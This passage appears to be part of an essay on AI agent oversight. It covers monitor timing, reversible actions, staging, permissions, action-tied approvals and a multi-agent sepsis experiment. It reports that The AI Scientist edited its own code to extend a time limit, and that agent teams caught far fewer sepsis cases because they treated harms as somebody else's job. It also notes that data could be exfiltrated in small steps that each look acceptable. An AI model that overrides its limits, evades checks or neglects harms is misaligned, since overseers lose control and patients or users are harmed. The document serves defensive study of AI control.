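Suppose an agent is about to delete 10,000 customer records at action 20, and the monitor notices a problem right after action 18. At five seconds per action, ten seconds remain. Even if the order to stop came immediately, a 35-second halt would be too late. Now suppose that the database only marks records as deleted and erases them a week later. The agent has still done the wrong thing at action 20, but the binding action is the erasure. The full hour of alerting, deciding and halting fits into that week more than 160 times. (The numbers for the database are invented.)

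Staging similarly lets the agent prepare a real action, such as an email or a software update, but the system holds it in a queue or on a test server until a check has passed or a set delay has run out. If the queue waits for approval, a slow reviewer delays the work but doesn't make it less safe.

A dry run gives the check more evidence as well as more time. The command lists what it would do, such as which files it would delete, without changing anything, so the check can examine some of the action's expected effects before the action is taken.

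None of these safeguards works for every action. A backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo the disclosure of a password. A test server may behave differently from the real one. Staged work can have effects before its release if other agents can read it, as Vaid's experiments with rejected cheats suggest. Even a "read-only" action such as a web search can send confidential text to an outside server.

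### What an operator can settle at the start

Permissions are the only safeguard that does not depend on a timely alarm, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot wire money. Passi and Singh list common limits, such as restricting an agent to certain folders and outside services, capping its computing time, and requiring approval before consequential actions. In August, OpenAI described isolating its riskier research jobs from the internet, with controls designed so that breaking out of one job would not by itself give access to other networks.

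Limits are useful only if the agent cannot change them. Passi and Singh recount how The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana AI, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit on its experiments, when it should have made the experiments faster. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such a rule also depends on the model following it, unlike a halt that cuts off the model's output from outside.

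An operator of a team of agents can also decide in advance who is responsible for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The program could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with everyone else discharged at $500 each, the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient.

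A single agent resolved this conflict more safely than a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents running on the same model. The team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, and about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often and were more likely to treat a harmful result they saw as somebody else's job.

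Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked better, but the effect was uneven across models. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work helped only modestly by itself. Only the combination of a safety lead and a specification reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent.

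The result supports appointing a safety lead at the start of a run, but nobody tested appointing one halfway through, so an early appointment may not be necessary. The safety lead can also act throughout the run, so part of the benefit may come from later checks.

### Plans that form later

A check at the start can cover only the request and perhaps a plan, and the agent may not yet have formed the intention behind a later irreversible action. This problem is more serious in long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal use of one such model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Approving the first plan would probably not prevent an action that the agent first considers hours later.

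This is a good argument against relying on early checks, but not against checks tied to actions. A rule that every payment needs approval applies at step 3 and at step 300, and the later check can draw on 300 steps of evidence. The rule applies regardless of when the agent formed its plan or whether a probe could have detected it, as long as the plan requires a payment. ECLoop does this for edits by evaluating its conditions whenever the agent proposes one.

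Such a rule covers only the actions somebody thought to list. An agent might also do harm through many small steps that each look acceptable, such as copying a confidential database one record at a time. OpenAI responded to its long-running model's failures partly by starting to monitor whole runs, which can detect patterns that a check on single actions would miss.

People may also stop reading what they approve. Passi and Singh point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its reviewers become complacent. If an agent asks for approval 200 times and is right 199 times, the reviewer gets used to saying yes. Keeping the list of binding actions short and making everything else reversible gives reviewers fewer requests to read and more time for each.
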